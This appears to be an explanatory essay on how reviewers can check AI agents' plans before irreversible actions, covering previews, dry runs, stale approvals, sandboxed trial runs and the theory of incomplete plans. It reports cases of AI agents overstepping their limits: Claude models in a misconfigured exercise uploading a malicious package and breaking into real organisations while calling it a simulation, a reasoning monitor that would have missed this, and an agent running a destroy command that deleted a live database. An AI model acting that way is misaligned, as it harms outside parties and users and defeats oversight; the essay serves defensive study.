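TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, against 18 for an agent working directly and 17 for one that planned first. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. The same model was both executor and verifier, so the verifier may miss the same problems as the executor.

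### A simulation that wasn't

In 2026 several Claude models attacked real organisations while working from a false assumption given to them by their testers. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. The testers had told them they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet. Anthropic reported three such incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, then added a fourth and a much fuller analysis in September.

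Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package for the fictional company to install. It put the package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their code, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those machines to enter a security firm's live database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called all this a simulation.

Dewar and colleagues would call "no internet access" a directed assumption, meaning one that planners make because they were told to. It was also load-bearing, because actions that are acceptable as an exercise in a simulation would be crimes outside it. There were signposts that the assumption was wrong. When PyPI's registration page tried to block bots, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but by its next action it had decided that it was probably in a simulated one.

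In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. By September it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing. When researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the tool outputs one at a time, the instances judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%.

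The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route. This fits RAND's advice that a signpost should be unambiguous, and suggests that a program should watch for the signpost. A simple test before the exercise began would have shown whether the machine could reach the internet.

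Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but instead assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. No reviewer was watching, but if one had been, an annotation reading "Assumption: this company has agreed to be attacked. Not checked." might have led them to stop the attack.

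A stated assumption can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation misled the monitor as well. Reviewers should look for independent evidence that a stated assumption is true.

### Assumptions the agent doesn't know it is making

An agent can list only the assumptions it is aware of. If it never considered whether the folders had copies, its plan wouldn't include the line that exposes the problem with the ledger. The stated budget and expected effects wouldn't expose it either, because the deletions would still fit both.

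People's plans have the same problem. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can know when a list of assumptions is complete. Eight of the 23 assumptions they found in one Army concept were implicit, and they thought implicit assumptions were the hardest to find and likely to be the most valuable.

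A reviewer can find a plan's assumptions without relying on the planner's self-knowledge, by looking at each choice in the plan and asking what would have to be true for it to be right. For example, suppose a backup plan deletes folders that it could have moved to cheaper storage. That makes sense only if nobody will need the folders again or if other copies exist. A reviewer, or a second model with no stake in the plan, can work this out from the word "delete" without asking the agent.

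The second model should probably start without the agent's history. The fresh instances of Mythos 5 recognised evidence that the original instance had explained away, even though they were the same model. Questioning the original was less reliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

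Lists of assumptions also improve with use. RAND's planners carried each important assumption over to the next round of planning. A company could do the same by adding "every deleted folder has another copy" to its template after the first loss or, better, by making it a precondition that a program checks. Neither step helps with the first loss, so the company also needs a hedge that works whichever assumption is false, such as keeping deleted folders recoverable for a month.

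## Previews and lists of changes before an action is approved

Software can often work out what a step would change before the change becomes permanent, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the effects an agent says it expects. The result is a preview, also called a dry run. It often takes the form of a diff, a list of the differences between two versions of something, such as the company drive now and after the deletions.

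Tools produce previews in three main ways:

- **Computed preview.** The tool compares its model of the system with what the user has asked for, and calculates the changes.
- **Server-side dry run.** The tool sends the real request to the live system, which processes it but doesn't save the result.
- **Trial run.** The tool carries out the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can restore afterwards, and records what happens.

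### How Terraform computes a plan

HashiCorp's Terraform is a tool for setting up servers, databases and networks. The user writes a configuration, which describes what should exist. Terraform also keeps a state file, its record of the real objects it manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform produces a preview in three steps:

1. It reads the current condition of every object in its records and brings the records up to date. This step is the refresh.
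2. It compares the configuration with those records.
3. It lists the changes that would make the real objects match the configuration, without making any of them.

Terraform's preview marks objects it will create with a plus sign and objects it will destroy with a minus sign. The last line gives totals, such as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user gives one object a new secret value. Terraform can't update that value in place, so the preview shows that it will destroy the object and create a new one, and labels the value "forces replacement". If the object were a database, the preview might be the user's only warning that a small edit would delete the data.

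Terraform can't calculate everything in advance. A cloud provider assigns an ID only when it creates an object, so the preview shows "(known after apply)" instead of the ID. This is useful because the reviewer can see what is missing. Other omissions are harder to notice. According to IBM, since version 1.2 Terraform has reported changes made outside Terraform only if they relate to something it proposes to modify.

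A Terraform user can save the plan to a file. Applying that file makes only the changes in it, and Terraform doesn't ask for approval again. Without a saved plan, Terraform calculates a new one when the user runs the apply command, so a team that reviewed an earlier preview has to check the new one too. The saved file stores passwords as plain text, even those that Terraform hides on screen, so it is safer to send reviewers the printed version.

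The result can still differ from the preview. If the user turns off the refresh to save time, Terraform works from old records and may produce a wrong plan. A file that the configuration reads may change before the plan runs, which caused the error one user reported in *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*. A run can also fail partway, leaving the system in a state that the preview didn't show.

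### A deleted database

In February 2026 an AI agent used Terraform to delete a live database. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but there is as much to learn from the two previews involved.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a new website to the Terraform project that already ran his course platform. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the platform and planned to build it again. He recalled in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the preview listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The preview was accurate, and the number alone showed that something was wrong. But he had turned off permission prompts, so Claude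 was already applying the plan as he took in the number.

Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, and Claude unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. Claude then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Terraform's records now covered the live platform, but Grigorev believed they covered only the duplicates, so the suggestion made sense to him. The command ran with automatic approval and deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

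Terraform builds a preview for this command too. Unless automatic approval is on, it lists everything it will destroy, warns that there is no undo, and waits for the user to type "yes". That list would have included the live database. It might still have understated the damage, because Amazon also deleted the nightly backups, and Grigorev hadn't known that would happen. A reviewer counting on those backups might have approved the deletion anyway. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

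Grigorev had reviewed only Claude's explanation of the command. When the state file changed, the command's text stayed the same but its effect changed completely. He now has the agent generate plans, reads them himself and runs the commands by hand.

### Dry runs on the live system

A computed preview can reflect only the rules available to the tool that produces it. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, used to offer only dry runs on the user's own computer. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), these dry runs missed checks that only the server performs, and users couldn't easily predict how the server would alter a request. The server may fill in default values, and an organisation can install its own programs, called admission controllers, that change or reject requests.

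In a server-side dry run, the request goes through all of these stages and the server returns the finished object without saving it. A companion command, `kubectl diff`, shows the user only the differences between that object and the live one. If the company's file server had a rule against deleting the 2019 accounts, a server-side dry run would return an error at ledger-2019, but a preview that the agent calculated from folder dates would not.

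A dry run can itself have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the feature's design document, gives the example of the controller that enforces usage quotas, which deducts from the quota as it processes a request. A careless dry run could therefore use up quota for something that is never created. To prevent this, the server processes a dry run only if every controller's developer has declared that the controller has no side effects in that mode, so the protection depends on the declarations being true.

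According to the documentation for Knative, which builds on Kubernetes, a server-side dry run doesn't launch any programs or contact outside systems. A request can therefore pass the dry run even if the program it describes will crash on startup.

### Thirty folders on Friday, thirty-one on Saturday

A computed preview of the backup plan could look like this:

```
- backup-01      20 GB
  ...
- ledger-2019    20 GB
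  ...
0 to add, 0 to change, 30 to destroy
```

Unlike the three-line plan and the script, this preview lists ledger-2019 by name. But the ledger's line looks like the other 29, and nothing marks the folder as the only copy. A reviewer who knows about the accounts may stop at that line, if they read that far. The tool could also show how many other copies of each folder exist, and then only the ledger's line would show zero.

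The script makes a new list when it runs, so if another folder passes 90 days between Friday's approval and Saturday's run, it deletes 31 folders instead of the 30 that were approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, because the facts change after someone checks them but before the program acts.

Deleting the thirty folders by name would keep the extra folder safe, but if a colleague saves new work in one of the thirty on Saturday morning, the script will delete that folder even though it is no longer old. Checking both names and dates still isn't enough, because someone may clear an archive that held the second copy of photos-a, which makes photos-a irreplaceable without changing anything in the folder itself.

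### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

One remedy is to tie the approval to the system state that the reviewer saw, and to check just before acting that it has not changed. Terraform does a simple version of this with saved plans. Each plan stores the serial number of the state file it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if that number has since changed, as a forum reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. The check covers only Terraform's own records, so the number stays the same if a colleague deletes a server through the provider's website. Terraform can also reject a plan when nothing important has changed, as another reply points out in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*.

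Zheng, Long and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). They ran 16 operations that agents perform on infrastructure, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, in a real database. After the information was read but before the action ran, another program changed something. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless.

| What the software checks just before acting | Unsafe actions, as a share of all runs | Share of harmless changes that blocked the action |
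|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record in question hasn't changed | 0% | 80% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions looks best here, but the software had a full list of the conditions that mattered in these runs. When the researchers added five dangers that weren't on the list, this check missed all of them. Checking the record caught three, because those dangers changed the record itself. All the checks missed the other two, which arose elsewhere in the system. In one, a new job began to depend on a file the agent was about to delete. The cleared archive in the backup example is a danger of this kind.

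For deleting backups, the stricter check on the record seems the better choice, because a wrong deletion may be permanent and a needless block just means the reviewer has to look again. On a system where harmless changes happen all the time, the same check could stop most of the work.

Much of the benefit comes from checking immediately before the action. In the busiest of the researchers' timed tests, with a delay of 0.3 seconds between reading and acting, 66% of the unchecked actions were unsafe. An ordinary check just before the action cut this to 0.2% or less. But when the researchers forced the change into the short gap between the check and the action, the ordinary check did no better than no check, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who could time the change.

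The software also has to store the version number itself. When a check relied on the number the model wrote in its proposal, 44% of the time Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and 15% of its decisions led to unsafe actions. Explaining why an action was blocked also helps. Small models tried the unsafe action again 48% of the time when told only that the version had changed, but 1.6% of the time when told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

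An approval should also identify what the reviewer approved. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify the version or the evidence that she saw. In their design, the system stores a fingerprint of the approved item, calculated from its contents, together with the evidence and the version of the rules in force. A separate component holds the password for the irreversible action, and it acts only if four things are true:

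1. The steps the agent actually took included the required kind of approval.
2. The approval was given under the same version of the rules.
3. The item still matches its fingerprint.
4. Any reuse of an earlier approval, or automatic approval, meets the policy's conditions.

If the reviewer approved a list of 30 folders, a list of 31 would have a different fingerprint and the component would refuse it. But the component compares only the lists and doesn't check the drive, so it wouldn't detect that someone had emptied the archive. The protection also fails if the agent has its own password for deleting folders, and the researchers note that coding agents often run commands with access to the user's credentials.

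Nobody has yet tested the design on a live workflow. The researchers' checker correctly sorted 999 artificial plans into those with the required approvals and those without, and their software reproduced the fingerprints of all 252,386 recorded items that it could test. They also simulated skipping reviews by reusing old approvals and applying automatic rules. On a set of translations, this avoided a quarter of the reviews, but in about 42% of those cases the result differed from the human reviewer's decision. A company that cleans its drive every month therefore has reason to be cautious about reusing last month's approval.

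### Running the command first

Tying an approval to a preview helps only if the preview is accurate, and most shell commands don't come with one. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a project. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" means, so the same command might delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one folder, but the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

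Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, recording the files it changes, the connections it attempts and any credentials it reads.
3. It condenses this record into a short report, typically under a kilobyte.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
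5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Since Caper keeps the run that it inspected instead of running the command again, nothing inside the container can change between check and use.

The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary programming requests that cause harm if the agent fulfils them naively, for example by leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

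Caper had harmful outcomes in 6.7% of the SABER tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. On YoloFS-Ext, the rate was 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the other six. The table includes three of the six. Auto Mode is Claude Code's built-in screening, TS-Guard is a model that judges proposed actions from their text, and YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes.

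| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between Auto Mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and judge model. YoloFS did badly on SABER partly because an agent can't undo sending a password. On YoloFS-Ext, YoloFS let the agent that had run the command decide whether to undo the changes, and the agent undid them in only 66 of the 102 dangerous runs.

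Another experiment compared observed effects with predicted ones. When a language model predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, fewer than with Caper. But the judge also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because the predictions left it uncertain. Users would probably switch off a system that blocked so much harmless work.

With Caper, the agent safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% with no approval step, and it declined or paused to ask the user about twice as often. The researchers ran each task once per system with one main agent model, and they did not test Caper against attackers trying to get around it. A malicious tool could act harmlessly when it detects a sandbox, or wait until later to do damage.

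Caper might not prevent the ledger's deletion either. A trial run of the backup script would show thirty deleted folders, which would fit the user's request to delete old backups. The hidden harms in YoloFS-Ext were easier to spot because they were plainly outside the request. In one case, Caper's judge detected that a database had shrunk during an update and blocked the command, partly because there was no backup. If the judge checked for a second copy of each folder, it could catch the ledger's deletion in the same way. A company drive is harder to put in a sandbox than a programming project, because colleagues keep saving files to it while the judge decides.

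### Effects that leave the sandbox

Neither EffectMatch nor restoring a snapshot can take back a sent email, so Caper turns the network off. A trial run can therefore show an attempted connection but not what the service would have done. If the backup plan copied folders to an outside storage company before deleting them, the trial could not show whether the copies would arrive.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's file changes to a temporary copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. The system then checks the whole task at once, which can expose problems that no single step shows, such as a chat message whose text derives from a password in a log file. It makes the file changes permanent and sends the messages only after this check.

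In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful action in time, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere. In one workflow, which resembles the backup plan, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions. A limit high enough to allow the clean-up wouldn't protect the ledger, just as the budget of thirty deletions wouldn't.

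An outbox lets a reviewer read an email or check a payment's amount and recipient before it is sent. It can't show what will happen afterward, when the recipient may forward the email or a paid supplier may ship goods that nobody wanted. Holding a message also delays any step that depends on the reply. If the agent plans to ask the finance team which folders it may delete, no preview can list the deletions until the team answers.

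People also react to changes that affect only a shared drive. If colleagues hear that old folders are being deleted, some may copy theirs into new ones, and the drive fills up again. A diff compares the drive before and after the deletions, so it leaves out these new copies.

A preview also doesn't show why anyone wants the change. The same thirty names would appear whether the user needed 500 GB by Monday or just thought the drive looked untidy. A reviewer who knew the reason could suggest deleting 25 folders and keeping the ledger in the first case, or ask whether the company needs to delete anything in the second.

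## Why a finite plan leaves some behaviour open

A preview can list every folder an agent is about to delete, but not what colleagues will do once they hear about it. Any plan for open-ended work leaves gaps like this. The usual argument for that claim is short:

1. The world can present more situations than any plan can list.
2. The right action depends on the situation.
3. So a finite plan either fixes the wrong action for some situation or leaves a choice to the executor.

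In the backup example, the Python script determines what happens to every folder, and it deletes ledger-2019. The three-line prose plan leaves the executor to decide what "old" and "remove" mean.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a plan needn't list situations one by one. The script's single loop works for forty folders or four million. For the argument to work, someone has to show that no rule short enough to write down gives the right action in every situation.

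### Counting the situations

The number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no unknown, so twenty unknowns give 1,048,576 cases. On the backup drive, each of the forty folders may or may not have another copy, which gives about 1.1 trillion.

In the 1980s some researchers hoped to prepare robots for every case in advance. Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* proposed a plan that specifies a reaction to each situation the planner anticipates, with no fixed starting point or sequence of steps. If somebody knocks over the blocks a robot is stacking, the robot looks up what to do next and carries on.

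Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans are usually too big to store. Suppose a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors, and its plan only has to settle whether to act. There are 2ⁿ situations with two possible answers each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. If the robot stores its plan as a circuit of *g* simple logic gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds and has two inputs. Each of those inputs, and the circuit's output, can come from any gate or sensor, which allows at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits. There are far fewer small circuits than plans, so most plans need enormous ones. By this formula, a typical plan for 20 sensors needs about 31,000 gates, and one for 40 sensors needs about 15 billion.

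Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, and useful ones aren't arbitrary. The same argument would show that vision and business data processing are impossible. Ginsberg had offered a test case, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 arrangements. Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version by copying any stack it sees. Blockhead makes its decisions with a circuit of 152 gates, and it acts correctly in all of the roughly 10⁵⁶ arrangements of 45 blocks.

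Blockhead does this by ignoring nearly everything. To dig out a block, it needs to detect that something is on top, but not what it is. The 152 gates don't include its visual system, which finds blocks by letter and keeps track of a few marked positions. The visual system does much of the processing, so the example doesn't show that 152 gates are enough for the whole job, but it does show that the number of situations a rule covers is a poor guide to its length.

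The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage.

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, later proved a more exact limit. No method can provide a universal plan for every planning problem that is small, answers quickly, and reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, collapses. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't. The task becomes easy if one requirement is dropped. A gigantic table can answer quickly, and a short program can work out a new plan at every step, though it may take impractically long. The theorem doesn't rule out a small, quick plan for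 a particular kind of problem, and Blockhead's plan is an example.

How a plan is shortened affects how easily a reviewer can check it. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that anything with a compact description has some structure. For example, twenty named routines, each running the previous one twice, can stand for over a million actions. The paper shows that a program can check plans of this kind efficiently, but that checking is harder when the compact form is a program that returns any numbered step of the plan on request. So a short plan can cover a great many cases and still be hard to check.

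### Conditions nobody lists

The second premise, that the right action depends on the situation, is true, but most facts about a situation make no difference. The server's colour, for example, doesn't affect the clean-up. The planner's problem is that facts which usually make no difference sometimes do.

However many conditions a planner writes down for an action, somebody will think of another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat, where the oars and rowlocks have to be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A rule for deleting backups has the same problem. A second copy should exist, be readable, and not be in an archive that somebody is about to clear. No running program should need the folder being deleted, and no court should have ordered the company to preserve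 it.

McCarthy imagines someone who, given the old puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals over a river, suggests using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When McCarthy rules that out, the person suggests a helicopter, and later objects that the boat might leak. Most people instead assume that the puzzle mentions everything relevant. McCarthy's circumscription formalizes this assumption, so the reasoner concludes that the boat works unless the known facts imply that something prevents it. He thought this step was safe in puzzles but only a conjecture in life. A new fact can overturn the conclusion without contradicting anything the reasoner knew before.

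The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. "Removing backup-01 makes it disappear" doesn't logically imply that backup-02 is still there. For forty possible removals, each leaving 39 other folders in place, a planner working in plain logic would need 1,560 extra statements just to cover where the folders are. STRIPS and its descendants avoid this by assuming that an action changes nothing except its listed effects. The remaining difficulty of listing the right effects is called the ramification problem.

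Pollock shows in *Planning Agents* why nobody can list the effects that matter once and for all, because which effects matter depends on the rest of the plan. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which a planner can normally ignore. But if the cat is balanced on a board that is about to give way, the extra weight is the most important effect. Similarly, deleting photos-a leaves photos-b as the last copy, which matters only if the plan also deletes photos-b.

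Pollock thinks much of the qualification problem goes away if planners stop looking for guarantees. People look for plans that will probably work, and consider only the complications that seem likely. That is sensible for feeding a cat, where they can try again after a failure, but less reassuring when deleting thirty folders, because the unlikely exception may be the only folder the company can't replace.

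The argument holds up better if its first premise is that nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter in open-ended work. A planner that knows which facts matter can write a short rule for a trillion cases. The gap left by unlisted assumptions is one example of the list being incomplete. Rice's theorem puts a separate limit on checking programs.

### Plans that leave room on purpose

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans are useful partly because they are partial. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* illustrates this with a plan to feed a family for a weekend. The plan includes pasta on Saturday, but not how many grams of cheese to buy or whether the oil goes into the trolley before the pasta. The shopper can settle those details more easily in the shop.

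A partial plan also saves thought. Once the shopper has decided on pasta, they can ignore options that don't fit and work out only the steps that pasta requires. Pollock adds that open details leave room for other plans. Someone who intends to do a job "this afternoon", rather than scheduling it to the second, can fit in an unexpected phone call.

For the backups, the order of deletion is a good detail to leave open. If a colleague is reading backup-07, the agent can delete backup-08 first and come back. Leaving the meaning of "old" open has no such benefit, because the agent learns nothing during the work that would make it a better judge than the reviewer of which folders the company can spare.

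The standard picture of plans in AI came from a 1960 book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who treated a plan as essentially a computer program that controls a sequence of operations. Bratman thought of intentions as commitments that guide action, but other researchers gave plans a smaller role. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, argued that people mostly improvise, deciding again at each moment what to do next, and that a plan only helps with those decisions, as in the plan-as-communication view that he and Chapman favoured.

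The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had reached a similar view from studying how people use machines. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) contrasts European navigators, who chart a course and steer by it, with navigators from Truk in the Pacific, who set off towards an island and respond to wind and waves as they go. In her view the Europeans are also responding to conditions, and the chart helps them do so. She later compared a plan to a map, which nobody would say controls the traveller's movements.

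This describes the coding agents Liu and colleagues studied rather well, since the agents treated their plan as advice rather than a script. Advice relies on a capable executor. Chapman wrote that plans can be much simpler than the activity they describe because their users can be "depended on to act sensibly". A careful archivist, for example, might carry out the instruction "remove the old backups" very well. Agre also assumed that the everyday world is benign, so that most mistakes are easy to fix, which isn't true of a permanent deletion.

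### When to think again

An agent with a partial plan also has to decide when to reconsider decisions already in the plan. If it never does, it will ignore the note in ledger-2019 that reads "only copy, do not delete", but it gains little from having a plan if it reconsiders everything at every step.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed an artificial agent around Bratman's theory and gave it a filter that discards options incompatible with its plan. A second mechanism, the filter override, is meant to let through the few incompatible options that deserve another look. Cariani stresses that the override has to take much less computation than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. With so little deliberation, the override will sometimes be wrong.

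Researchers tested such rules in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth more than its current target by a fixed margin. Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every tick, at intervals, or only after finishing the current job. The agents that finished each job first did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while those that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast.

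A points margin works only where options have points. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option outside its plan looks valuable enough on any one dimension that it can assess with almost no effort. He is concerned with missed opportunities, but the same design would suit warnings. For example, reading a date takes almost no time, so a date that changed this morning could trigger a slow byte-by-byte comparison of two 20 GB folders.

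He also separates reconsidering an intention from revising it. An agent that reconsiders deleting ledger-2019 and leaves it alone has dropped part of the approved plan, which is usually harmless, but if it decides to delete three newer folders instead, it has made a new plan. A reviewer could reasonably let the agent drop deletions on its own but require it to get approval before adding any.

### Who decides in the gaps

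Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each party should do in every circumstance. Often nobody foresaw the circumstance, or the clause would have cost more to negotiate than it was worth, or a court couldn't have verified the facts. Oliver Hart and others concluded that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover. For physical assets, the owner normally has that right.

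In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this to AI. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for each box it carries across a room, but forgets about the vase in its path. An employee with the same task would walk round the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems will need some equivalent. Language models have since learned a great deal about law and custom from their training text, so they can fill more of the gaps in their instructions than the robot could. The agent in the backup example may well know that companies have to keep their accounts, but it doesn't know that ledger-2019 is the only copy of some of them.

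When the plan is silent about the backups, the right to decide belongs in practice to whatever holds permission to delete them. That is the agent, unless somebody has arranged otherwise. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, suggest how to arrange it. They describe an agent's task as open when the conditions for a valid action are still unsettled as the agent works, and they divide what is unsettled into four "closure gaps":

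- **Semantic:** what exactly is the user asking for? Here, does "remove" mean delete?
- **Evidentiary:** which information may the agent rely on? Last Tuesday's list of copies may be out of date.
- **Procedural:** which method may it use? Perhaps it should move folders to a holding area first.
- **Institutional:** who has the authority? The finance team may have to agree before anyone deletes accounts.

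They define the size of each gap as the probability that the matter isn't yet specified well enough for the action. An agent facing a semantic gap should ask, and one facing an institutional gap should seek approval. They acknowledge that their claim that longer reasoning helps with neither is a hypothesis, since the paper proposes experiments but reports none. Both are executives of a firm that develops related systems. The division still helps with the ledger, because a more capable model that thought longer about the three-line plan would still have no authority to decide that the company can do without its 2019 accounts.

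### One rule for a trillion cases

The best reply to the incompleteness argument is that the planner can often write a rule instead of a list. The rule "Delete a folder only if another copy exists" covers all 1.1 trillion combinations of copied and uncopied folders, and it took only one extra precondition in the domain file.

However, the rule protects only what it mentions. The agent could still delete a folder that a running program needs, as long as a copy exists somewhere. The rule also needs a definition of "copy" that excludes damaged ones. If ten of the old folders held worthless files with no copy, the agent would have to keep those too, and might not free enough space. This problem doesn't arise in the backup example, because the agent can free the 500 GB without deleting the ledger.

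A rule of this kind limits the agent's actions but doesn't determine them. Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the actions that an agent may take without asking. Their example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may hold a seat if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must refer anything else to a person. An action must satisfy conditions of all four kinds, and when the agent can only estimate whether they hold, it needs more confidence for more serious actions. Being 96% sure that everything is in order might be enough to move a folder but not to delete it.

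Limits on single actions aren't always enough. Armesto and Kolb note that a company may let someone draft payments and approve them, but not do both for the same payment. The two photo folders also need a limit that covers the whole sequence of deletions.

### Closing the setting

Another reply is that some settings have no surprises. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, so someone could write down the right move for each. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, calls such settings bounded, meaning that somebody has decided in advance what to take into account. Most scientific theories are bounded too, and so was MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that dealt with diseases, symptoms and drugs. Nobody could tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died, because it had no way to represent previous patients.

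It is dangerous to treat a setting as bounded when it isn't. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's rate of cooling that it was 98 million years old, and he later reduced this to between 20 and 40 million. McCarthy says the calculations were correct. Kelvin had assumed that he knew of every source of heat, but nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. The Claude models that attacked real organisations made a similar mistake when they treated the internet as part of an exercise.

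People can sometimes close a setting instead of assuming it is closed. If the company stops everyone else from writing to the drive on Friday evening, the list of folders approved on Friday is still right on Saturday, and the agent can compare every folder with its copy once and rely on the result. But the legal duty to keep the accounts comes from outside the drive, so freezing the drive doesn't bring that duty into the plan.

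### Stopping to ask

A planner can also cover the unforeseen cases by telling the agent to stop and ask. Ginsberg discusses a version of this by Nils Nilsson, in which one entry in a universal plan is simply "plan". When the robot reaches such an entry, it works out what to do from scratch. Entries like these let a finite table cover every situation without being wrong in any of them. The choice is still open, but now the planner makes it, or the reviewer does if the entry is "ask".

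The agent then has to recognise that it has reached such a case. Ginsberg thought that somebody has to mark the cases explicitly, and the backup plan bears him out:

| Instruction to the agent | Questions to the reviewer | What happens to ledger-2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if a folder looks unusual | Probably none | The agent deletes it, because it looks like the others |
| Ask before deleting a folder with no verified copy | One | The reviewer decides |
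| Ask before every deletion | Thirty | The reviewer decides, if still paying attention at the nineteenth question |

The second instruction works because somebody had already thought about copies. For dangers that nobody has thought of, what the agent does depends on the plan's default. If the plan lists when to ask, the agent will act in any case that isn't listed, whereas if it lists when to act, the agent will ask. Listing when to act is safer but takes more of the reviewer's time, which is probably worthwhile for permanent deletions.

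Stopping can also do damage. An agent that is moving folders one file at a time might stop with half the accounts in one place and half in another, so it should ask its questions before the first step that it can't safely leave unfinished.

### What the reviewer approves

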